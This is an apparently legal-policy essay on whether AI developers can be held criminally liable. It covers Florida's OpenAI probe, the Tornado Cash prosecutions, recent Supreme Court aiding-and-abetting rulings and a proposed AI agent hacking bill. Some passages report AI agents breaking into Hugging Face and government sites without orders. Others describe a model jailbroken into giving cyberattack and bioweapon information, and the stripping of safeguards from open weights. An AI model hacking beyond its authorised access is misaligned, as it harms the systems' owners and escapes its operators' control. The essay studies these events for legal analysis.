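In their first subpoenas, prosecutors asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on handling users who threaten to harm themselves or others, cooperating with the police, and reporting possible crimes. They also requested the company's public statements about the shooting, its organisation charts for three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates. The policies can show which safeguards OpenAI had and whether it changed them, but not what any one executive knew about the risk.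 The charts and staff lists would help prosecutors decide whom to question about that. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that Uthmeier said he would decide whether to charge the company after seeing what the subpoenas produced.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. She added that the company contacted the police about the account after the shooting. In civil suits over the same attack, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

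Uthmeier answers this kind of defence by saying that "AI is not a silent tool", because it "picks the hour, chooses the place" and talks a person through the plan (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). He has a point about the help itself, since a chatbot fits its answer to the question and can contribute to a crime far more specifically than a mixer, which treats every coin alike. But specific help from a machine does not show that anyone at the company intended it.

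The investigation has widened since April, but no charges against OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. Uthmeier's office extended it to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In September he said the criminal inquiry was continuing and that more subpoenas would follow within about a week. He won a full term in November, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Uthmeier Defeats Rodriguez To Win Full Term*, so he can finish the inquiry he began.

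Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case that began on 1 June. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Proof of that would help the criminal inquiry with its first step. The civil claims, for unfair trade practices and public nuisance, don't require Florida to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a gunman. In late September, Uthmeier made a further filing in the case to prevent OpenAI development, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

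A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 fits the four-step argument better than the Florida case. OpenAI had banned the alleged gunman months earlier, and he opened another account. According to Michigan Public, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's systems had flagged his posts and that staff considered telling the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI's staff therefore knew about one dangerous user and could have called the police as a further safeguard. But the company had tried to stop serving him by banning him, whereas Storm never tried to stop serving the thieves who used his website.

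### What changes when the company hosts the model

Florida is investigating a company that runs its own model. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) uses fourteen verbs to describe what the defendants do with ChatGPT, from "own, operate, control" to "supply, and distribute". Ten of them could also describe a developer who releases open weights, at least before anyone downloads the model. The other four (operate, control, maintain and manage) don't describe anything that developer does with a copy on someone else's machine, and these four matter most for continued service.

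A later gunman could put Ikner's questions to a copy of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on his own computer. He might get similar answers, so the model's contribution to the crime could be just as specific. But OpenAI would have no log of the conversation, no account to close and nothing to report to the police. Its last act would be uploading the model, perhaps years before the shooting and before the gunman had planned anything. If prosecutors found the conversation on his computer, they could use it to prove what he asked, but not what OpenAI knew.

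A prosecutor could respond that the company refused a safeguard by publishing the weights instead of hosting the model, which would have let it monitor users and cut them off. This is the best version of the argument against a company that releases weights, and it is somewhat persuasive if the company's own tests showed that the model was dangerous. Publishing despite a serious known risk may be reckless, but the four-step argument was about developers who know that criminals are already using their service and keep running it.

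### No Section 1960 for AI models

A more basic problem with the comparison to mixers is that there is no offence to charge AI developers with. Section 1960 covers only one kind of business, so prosecutors had to prove that Storm agreed to run a money transmitter and knew it was moving criminal money. They did not have to prove that he wanted any theft to succeed.

Federal law has no equivalent for AI models. Nobody needs a federal licence to publish weights, and no general statute makes it a crime to supply a model to the public knowing that criminals use it. Judges can't create such an offence themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal courts may punish only what Congress has made a crime.

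Storm's conviction under branch (C) did not depend on a licence either, as defenders of the position can point out, but prosecutors still needed a statute that named the business. Without one, they would have to charge aiding and abetting or conspiracy, which require proof that the defendant intended the crime to succeed. Venable attributes the mixed verdict in Storm's case to the difficulty of proving intent on the laundering and sanctions counts. The jury's deadlock on those counts can't confirm this, but the only charge that led to a conviction in either mixer case was one prosecutors could prove without showing that the developer wanted the underlying crimes to happen.

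One federal offence, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, comes closer. It prohibits providing material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation, and the supporter need only know that the organisation is designated or that it engages in terrorism. A company that sold hosted access to such a group with that knowledge could be guilty without sharing its aims. The offence fits a public upload poorly, because the releaser offers the file to everyone rather than to a particular group. It also would not cover support to an ordinary criminal gang.

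*Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) is the best authority for inferring intent from knowledge and continued sales. A drug company sold morphine by mail to a South Carolina doctor in quantities far beyond what his patients could need. It offered discounts for bulk orders and kept selling after federal officials warned it that convicted doctors had been buying from it. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy. The company knew of the misuse, kept supplying the drug, profited and refused to change, which is close to the four steps of the argument against AI developers.

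But the Court relied heavily on the kind of product sold. Three years earlier, in *Falcone*, it had refused to treat people who supplied sugar to bootleggers as conspirators. It distinguished the cases partly because sugar is an ordinary article of trade, while the law restricts morphine. A huge order for a restricted drug gives the seller a reason for suspicion that an order for sugar does not. A general-purpose AI model is closer to sugar in this respect, because anyone may lawfully publish or download it. A court might treat a model altered for breaking into networks and advertised to thieves more like morphine, because it has fewer innocent uses, but prosecutors would already have the advertisement as evidence of intent.

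Florida's aiding statute has the same limitation. It names no business and, under the state's standard jury instruction, requires conscious intent that the crime take place. In September, while his investigation was still open, Uthmeier asked for a new law that would make companies criminally liable when an AI product they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His request suggests he doubts that the existing statute is enough, even against a company that hosts its own chatbot.

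## The case for charging only the person who misuses the tool

Storm and his supporters deny that a developer becomes guilty by continuing his work after he learns that criminals use it. "You prosecute the criminal, not the toolmaker," Storm wrote in August 2026. The DeFi Education Fund and many open-source advocates agree with him, and both Galeotti and the FBI's director have expressed similar views. Their best legal support comes from three recent Supreme Court decisions, all in civil cases, about companies whose customers broke the law.

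### What the toolmakers argue

People use general-purpose tools lawfully, and a developer usually can't take one away from criminals without also taking it away from lawful users. At trial, Storm's lawyers described Tornado Cash as a neutral privacy tool of this kind, Mayer Brown reported. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in January 2026 that he uses such tools, including Storm's. He praised Storm's software for still working years after Storm stopped maintaining it, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026).

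Developers also say they cannot police strangers. The author of a free program doesn't know who runs it and, unlike the police, has no power to search a suspect's computer or subpoena a bank. Even a developer who could have done more has not agreed to a crime by failing to prevent it, just as a hardware shop does not join a conspiracy to burgle a house by selling a crowbar to a man who looks suspicious.

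One difficulty with this position is that the criminal is often out of reach. American police cannot arrest the Lazarus Group's hackers in North Korea, so a rule of prosecuting only the criminal would have left nobody to prosecute. Supporters can answer that a thief's escape doesn't make anyone else guilty. That is correct as law, but it won't satisfy the victims, and prosecutors turn to the developer partly because they can't reach the thief.

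### Storm's comparison with OpenAI and Google

On 14 August 2026 Storm posted about North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and whose salaries help to pay for the regime's weapons. He quoted reporting that they routinely used OpenAI's ChatGPT for writing and coding, and preferred Google's Gemini for altering images and forging documents. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash Co-Founder Roman Storm Challenges Google and OpenAI Over DOJ Logic* (2026), Storm said both companies had long known of this and still collected subscription revenue. He proposed that the government treat them as it had treated him, by searching employees' messages for signs that they knew and seeking sanctions charges that carry 20 years in prison. He wrote that it would be "absurd" to jail the companies' founders, and that it was also absurd to prosecute him.

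Whether Storm's comparison to ChatGPT holds depends on which version of the government's case he is answering. At the April hearing, prosecutors put forward a broad version, in which every step Storm took to further the service was a crime. Storm is right that it would be absurd, by the same reasoning, to treat every improvement to ChatGPT as a crime once OpenAI had learned of one North Korean subscriber.

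But prosecutors also argued more narrowly that Storm misled a victim and announced a sanctions filter he privately expected to fail. Nothing in his post suggests that OpenAI or Google did anything similar. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to a North Korean job scheme. If its staff had privately agreed that the bans were for show, the two cases would be much more alike.

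North Korean workers, whom American officials number in the thousands, are also at most a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, while estimates of the criminal share of Tornado Cash's money run from 15 percent to about half. Laundering means hiding where money came from, and a mixer does that to every coin, so it also performs part of the crime. A program that ChatGPT writes for a North Korean worker may be entirely lawful. Gemini's forged documents are closer to what a mixer does.

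The sanctions charge is also a weak basis for the comparison. A criminal conviction under the sanctions law requires a wilful violation, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company knew it was serving North Koreans and knew this was illegal. Even in Storm's case, the jury could not agree on that charge.

Storm might have made a stronger comparison with an open-weight model. OpenAI and Google can close a North Korean worker's account, which gives them more control over their users than Storm had over the pools. A developer who releases a model's weights has no account to close when the same worker runs the model on his own laptop.

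### Social media companies and gun makers

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided terrorism through the services they offered the public. The family of Nawras Alassaf, whom a member of ISIS killed in an attack on a nightclub in Turkey, sued the companies under a statute that lets victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to it. They said ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew and did too little about it. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court's rule is that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

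The companies had dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with more than a billion other users, and had not advised the group or given it special treatment. Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects", according to Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*.

Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to physical goods in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers illegally sell guns to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it, but rejected the suit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints her reasons.

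Kagan first set out the general law, under which a plaintiff normally has to identify the particular crimes the defendant assisted. If the plaintiff alleges assistance with a whole category of crime, that assistance must be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. An ordinary merchant is not liable for customers' crimes just because he knows that some customers will misuse his goods. He becomes liable if he also promotes the crime.

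Mexico's complaint failed on each point. It did not name the rogue dealers or identify a particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think that the manufacturers watched individual dealers. Mexico also objected that the manufacturers made military-style rifles and guns with Spanish-language names, though law-abiding people bought those too, and that they had not developed serial numbers that criminals couldn't deface. Kagan answered that a manufacturer does not join in a crime by failing to make a design improvement that the law does not require.

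This answer undercuts one step in the case against toolmakers, the claim that the developer refused a safeguard. It applies especially well to developers who release open-weight models. A company may publish a model, a stranger may remove its safeguards and repost it, and an operator unknown to the company may then download that version. The company is at least as far removed from the operator as the gun makers were from the dealers.

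The decision's reach is limited because Congress has given gun makers a special immunity from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, and AI developers have no such statute. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that even gun makers did not get complete protection. The difference matters less in a criminal case. The immunity explains why Mexico had to show aiding and abetting rather than just negligence, but a prosecutor charging someone as an accomplice must show that anyway. Kagan also took her principles from general law, and her example of a culpable supplier was a criminal defendant, the morphine seller in *Direct Sales*.

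Both sets of plaintiffs also lost before trial, when judges assume plausible allegations are true. Prosecutors must meet a far higher standard of proof, but they can search a developer's messages before choosing charges, as they did with Storm and the Samourai founders.

Those messages separate the two mixer cases. The Samourai founders had invited criminals to use their mixer, while the social media companies in *Taamneh* had not encouraged ISIS in that way. Storm treated thieves like everyone else, which helps him under *Taamneh*. But he knew of specific thefts because the victims wrote to him, so the case against him isn't vague in the way that made Mexico's fail. If Tornado Cash was a financial business that had to check its customers, the government could also argue that Storm had a duty to act. Federal law places no such general duty on people who publish AI models.

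### Knowledge is not enough in *Cox*

On 25 March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The monitoring firm MarkMonitor had sent Cox, which sells internet access to millions of homes and businesses, more than 163,000 notices that people were using its connections to pirate music. Sony and other record companies said Cox kept repeat offenders online for the subscription money while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs in Cox v* (2026).

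These facts closely match the argument for charging developers because the company received warnings, kept serving and profiting from the people they concerned, and rejected stricter safeguards. The Fourth Circuit found this sufficient, holding that supplying a product while knowing the recipient will use it to infringe copyright is "exactly the sort of culpable conduct" that creates liability.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to infringement. "Mere knowledge" is not enough, Thomas wrote (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Supreme Court Sides 9-0 With Cox in Copyright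 Case*, 2026). Cox had not encouraged piracy, and internet access has many other uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. She objected that an internet provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated material and face no liability, according to Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. She would have applied ordinary aiding-and-abetting law, under which a court can infer intent if the provider's knowledge is specific enough and its help culpable enough. In her view, Cox was not liable because the notices it received identified internet connections, not the people using them, as the law firm Procopio explains. A single connection might serve a family, a student residence or a café.

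Her approach is closer to how a criminal court would handle a charge of aiding and abetting. It would protect someone who releases a model and knows only that some gangs use it, but would give less protection to a company that rents hosted access to a gang it can name.

### Storm cites *Cox*, and prosecutors answer

Storm's lawyers cited *Cox* to Judge Failla the week after the decision. Prosecutors replied on 7 April, two days before the hearing on his motion for acquittal. They called the ruling "inapposite" and said that Storm had behaved nothing like Cox, according to Inner City Press (2026). The Block reports that they described Cox's system for dealing with known infringers as "98% effective" and Storm's response to crime as "window dressing at best". They said he had told victims that he had little control over the protocol, although he and his partners made more than 250 changes to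 its infrastructure in the period covered by the charges. According to the prosecutors, the partners had also discussed feasible ways to reduce crime and decided against them.

The contrast with Cox's system is weaker than prosecutors suggest. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it had not encouraged piracy, but under Thomas's rule a company doesn't induce a crime merely by doing little to stop it. The alleged lies are better evidence, because a person who deceives a victim may be protecting the thief. The 250 changes prove that Storm could alter the website and other surrounding parts, but not that he could alter the pools that held the stolen money.

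Prosecutors have other good reasons to resist *Cox*. The Court was deciding when one private party must pay another under copyright law, so the ruling does not bind Failla on a criminal statute. It also helps Storm least on the count that matters most to him, his conviction for conspiring to violate branch (C) of Section 1960. Congress made knowledge that the money is criminal an element of that offence, and a rule that knowledge doesn't prove intent cannot remove liability that a statute bases on knowledge. That rule could help him at a retrial for conspiracy to launder money or violate sanctions, where the government must show that he meant to join in.

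The government's position in *Cox* is awkward for its prosecutors. The Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, argued that a provider is liable only if it has culpable intent, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. The Court's reasoning "closely tracked" that argument, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. Prosecutors can say that the Solicitor General was discussing copyright, but someone can know about hacking without wanting it to happen, just as with copyright infringement.

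Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects litigants to cite *Cox* in disputes over "errant AI actors" that were not designed to misbehave. A developer who releases a model's weights could also cite it by analogy, because a general-purpose model is not tailored to hacking and publishing it does not invite people to hack. *Cox* would not help a group that removes a model's safeguards and recommends the result for ransomware, because that group does invite hacking.

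### Code as speech

Storm also argues that if code is speech, the First Amendment bars the government from punishing him for publishing it. His lawyers put this argument at the end of a 59-page reply brief, and three older appeals court cases may explain why.

In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, because programmers use source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to exchange ideas. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never reached a new decision. The panel's opinion in *Bernstein*,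 though well known, is therefore not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling in 2000. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But the court said the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, and it sent the case back for the trial court to weigh them.

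The Second Circuit's 2001 decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* matters most for Storm because it binds Judge Failla. Eric Corley published a hackers' magazine and had posted a program called DeCSS, which decrypts DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech, even in a form that normally only a machine would read. But it upheld an order forbidding him to post the program, because the order targeted what DeCSS did and not any idea it expressed.

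Open-source advocates often distinguish between publishing code and using it. On that view, Storm was speaking when he posted the pools' code, and the thief was acting when he ran stolen coins through the pools. Prosecutors can accept this distinction and still argue that Storm did more than publish, since he also ran a website. Failla took much the same approach in 2024 when she refused to dismiss the case. But *Corley* shows that the distinction protects publishers less than its defenders suppose, because Corley lost even though he had only published. The court reasoned that anyone could download the program and unlock a film with a few clicks, so posting it had an immediate practical effect that Congress could regulate.

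The First Amendment also does not protect people who publish instructions in order to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals. So when the charge is aiding and abetting, the constitutional argument adds little to the argument about intent. Calling the code speech is unlikely to save a developer if prosecutors prove he meant to help a crime, and if they can't prove it, he should be acquitted without a constitutional defense. The First Amendment would be a stronger defense against a law that banned publication itself.

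### Whether weights are speech

Weights are harder to fit into these cases than source code is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b consists of about 117 billion numbers set by an automated training process, and a person who read them would learn nothing about what the model does. The reasoning in *Bernstein*, that programmers read code to understand one another's ideas, does not apply to weights.

A releaser can still argue that weights are speech. The *Corley* court protected machine-readable code and compared it to a text in a language few people know. Researchers use software to study weights and learn how a model represents an idea or why it makes a mistake, much as a musician might study a score. And in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribe, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, and weights are information in at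 least that sense.

The score comparison is the weakest of these. A composer writes a score to tell musicians what to play, but nobody chose the numbers in a model to tell researchers anything. Researchers learn from weights as biologists learn from cells, which are not speech. *Sorrell* is more promising because it did not depend on an author with a message. The government could respond by citing *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, in which the Second Circuit in 2000 refused full protection to software that generated buy and sell instructions for customers. The seller expected customers to follow the instructions mechanically, without considering them, so the program worked like a machine. Most people who download weights also want to run them rather than study them.

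A court could reasonably decide either that model weights are speech or that they are not. The source code and technical paper that usually accompany a model have a much stronger claim to be speech. If a court treated weights as speech, it would probably follow *Corley* and ask whether the government was regulating what the model does, as it clearly would be in a prosecution over break-ins.

### *Van Loon* and code that nobody controls

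In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the developers' clearest victory, six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions that the Treasury had imposed in 2022 on the software's website and dozens of its blockchain addresses. They argued that the law let the Treasury sanction "the rogue persons and entities who abuse" the software, but not the software itself. The trial judge rejected their constitutional claims and they did not appeal on those, so the victory did not depend on free speech.

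The Treasury's power covered only "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out, which nobody can do with the unalterable pools. He added that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett held that the pools were neither, and that even under those definitions property had to be something a person could own.

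He did not extend this reasoning to the parts of Tornado Cash that people could still change, such as the register of relayers, because their developers controlled them and could disconnect them. The ruling also left prosecutors free to charge people, and eight months later a New York jury convicted Storm for his part in the business around the same pools.

Like the pools, downloaded weights can't be recalled or altered by the releaser. But they are much easier to own. Each copy is a file on somebody's computer, which that person can delete or refuse to share. Many releasers also assert rights over their models through a licence that users are asked to accept, which could undermine a releaser's claim in court that nobody owns the weights. Willett's point about effectiveness applies better to weights, because an order against a published model would bind law-abiding users while a gang could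 go on running its copy.

Willett called the Treasury's worries about foreign launderers "undeniably legitimate" and acknowledged that the sanctions statute dates from the Carter administration. He wrote that Congress might update the statute to cover mixing software, but that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under the existing law.

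## The case for a new offence written for AI developers

The arguments for charging developers and for charging only the misuser both assume that someone intended the crime. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without orders, there may be no such person. Supporters of a third position want Congress to define what developers must do to prevent break-ins and to punish those who don't do it, whether or not anyone intended the crime. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill of this kind, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

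### Why supporters want a new statute

Criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible. Generative AI strains that approach by "blurring the line between tool and seemingly independent actor", in the words of Just Security. Hacking law in particular assumes that a human intended the break-in, and Congress may need to act, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*

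An AI agent sent to survey hospital waiting times might break through a login page, though neither its operator nor its developer wanted it to. Nobody can put the agent on trial, but the hospital suffers the same damage as if a criminal had broken in. Supporters of a new offence focus on who could have prevented the damage most easily. That is often the developer, who can test a model for hacking ability and train it to stop at login pages before anyone runs it.

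A statute could also require AI developers to adopt safeguards, a duty that existing law lacks and that Congress, unlike prosecutors and judges, can impose. The gun makers defeated Mexico's suit partly because no law required the safeguards that Mexico wanted.

A new offence would also be fairer than stretching an old crime. Roman Storm's indictment was the first clear sign that prosecutors considered a mixer like his a money transmitter. AI developers could read the new rule before they released anything. Because the Constitution forbids punishing an act that was legal when a person did it, a developer who had already published a model could not be charged under it for that upload, but could perhaps be charged for leaving the download page up afterwards.

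### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley emphasized this case at a hearing of the Senate homeland security subcommittee he chairs. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and AI companies had since disclosed other break-ins, including some into government websites. Hawley invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to attend.

Hawley treated agents as products. He said that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He also said, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The two statements support different laws. Civil law can make a company pay for damage without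 a criminal offence, but sending someone to prison normally requires some personal fault.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but the substitution also supplies the element that prosecutors lack. Unlike software, an employee has a mind that can be guilty, and a court can attribute an employee's crime to the company. The comparison works even less well for open-weight models, because an agent run by a stranger acts for the stranger, not the releaser.

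Ohm told the senators that victims could already sue for negligence or over a defective product, and that federal and state regulators could treat an agent's break-in as an unfair or deceptive business practice. He saw a gap mainly in criminal law, where hacking and other offences require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Two of his proposals to Congress concerned liability for agents' actions. One would let victims sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA for losses from an agent's cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The other would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

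Both proposals are mainly about compensation, so Ohm's testimony supports Hawley's account of the problem more than his solution. Members of Congress have also proposed civil bills. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would classify AI systems as products so that people they harm could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue the companies that build AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

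### What Hawley and Murphy propose

The bill has three main provisions, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese report compiled from wire stories:

- Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack.
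- The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general could act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking offences.

Both operators and developers would face criminal as well as civil liability.

Read literally, the wording about operators requires the agent to be reckless, but courts have no way of finding a state of mind in software. Roll Call summarised the plan as liability for "reckless deployment", which makes more sense because the operator is the one who must be reckless. On that reading, an operator who has watched an agent force three logins and leaves it running would be guilty after the fourth, even if he never wanted it to force any. The CFAA already punishes people who cause damage recklessly, but only when they broke in on purpose. Removing that condition would close much of the gap for agents that have an operator.

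The developer provision goes further than Hawley did at the hearing. He spoke there of companies that make a product recklessly, and recklessness requires awareness of the danger. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it can also cover a developer who was unaware of the danger. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, gives the wording as "knew, or had reason to know", which lawyers often distinguish from "should have known". A person has reason to know something if facts he already has point to it, whereas he should have known it if a careful person would have found out. A small laboratory that never tested its model for hacking could therefore be guilty under "should have known" but innocent under "had reason to know".

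For capable models, the difference may not last long. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might hack. After a second, third or fourth incident, "we can't say that anymore". If he is right, every developer of an advanced model now has reason to know its agents might hack, and the offence depends almost entirely on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

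The enforcement provision adds less than it seems to. People who deliberately use an agent to hack can already be charged, and attempt and conspiracy require intent, so neither can cover carelessness. The part about state attorneys general could matter more. They don't ordinarily prosecute federal crimes, but they often bring civil suits under federal statutes. Even a power to sue would let an official such as Florida's James Uthmeier pursue a developer whom the Justice Department had decided not to charge.

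Murphy said that executives whose products do damage could go to jail. Under the CFAA, recklessly causing damage currently carries up to one year in prison for a first offence, or up to five years if, for example, it costs victims $5,000 within a year or impairs medical treatment. If the new offences carried the same penalties, a developer could face the same five-year maximum as Storm does for conspiring to violate Section 1960.

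For the civil part to work, Congress would also have to change a rule in the CFAA, which lets victims sue hackers but bars suits under the same section for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added the bar in 2001 to protect software makers from the kind of claim that Hawley and Murphy want to allow.

Accounts differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Hawley said in a press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, that they had "announced" it. LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless it passes before January, the senators will have to introduce it in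 the new Congress.

### Whether a releaser counts as a developer

The break-ins that prompted the bill involved companies running their own closed models. OpenAI both built and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would fall under both provisions. With an open-weight model, several parties may share those roles. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist strips out its safeguards, a start-up adds the software that turns it into an agent, and a clinic runs the agent. The clinic is the operator, but any of the other three might be the developer.

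The bill covers developers of AI agents, and weights alone aren't an agent. They become one when somebody adds software that gives the model a goal, lets it use tools and keeps it running. On a narrow reading, only the start-up that adds this software is the developer. A prosecutor could argue for a broader reading if the company that released the weights had trained the model to use tools and advertised it for that purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Unless the bill settles this with a definition, that company would have a good defence, because courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The provision therefore clearly applies to a company that releases a finished agent, but only arguably to one that releases weights.

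Congress could remove the doubt, and a California bill shows one way to do it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered the largest models and relied on civil penalties. It made the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one, which made that person the developer of the new version. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original company would have remained responsible for nearly every copy with its safeguards removed. The rule was clear, but it made developers responsible for preventing changes they could not stop.

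### Reasonable safeguards for weights that anyone can retrain

Because a releaser can't monitor or shut down a downloaded copy, its safeguards have to be in place before publication.

Testing is the easiest precaution to require. A releaser can measure whether the model breaks into practice networks, and whether it does so when its instructions don't call for it. It could also train the model to stay within the access it has been given. Such training would help against accidents, because the clinic that runs the agent has no reason to remove it. It would help much less against criminals. The security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to 葉.

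A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted later training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The models could still use the information when given it, for example through a search tool, which agents usually have. Filtering is also harder for hacking than for biological weapons, because the knowledge needed to find and exploit a flaw overlaps with that needed to repair it.

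Keeping the weights private is the only safeguard that would reliably work. If a jury could find that a reasonable precaution to require, the provision would ban the release of capable open-weight models without Congress voting for a ban. A fairer statute would judge the releaser by the precautions it could take before publication and would specify whether a model can be too dangerous to publish. The releaser would then have to test the model, train it not to break into systems without being told to, and report the results honestly. This would reduce the risk from rogue agents, which the bill is meant to address, and leave prosecutors to charge the people who deliberately remove safeguards.

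### Prison, vagueness and China

The most serious objection is to imprisoning people for carelessness. American law does this occasionally. Edward Hanousek, who supervised a railway construction project in Alaska, was at home when a worker there hit an oil pipeline with a digger, spilling oil into a river. He received six months in prison for negligently discharging oil, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 1999. Another federal statute punishes a ship's captain whose neglect kills someone, but it punishes an executive of the company that owns the ship only if he "knowingly and willfully" allowed the neglect. A law that carried out Murphy's threat to jail executives would need a similar distinction, because the head of a large AI company may know little about how its staff chose a particular safeguard.

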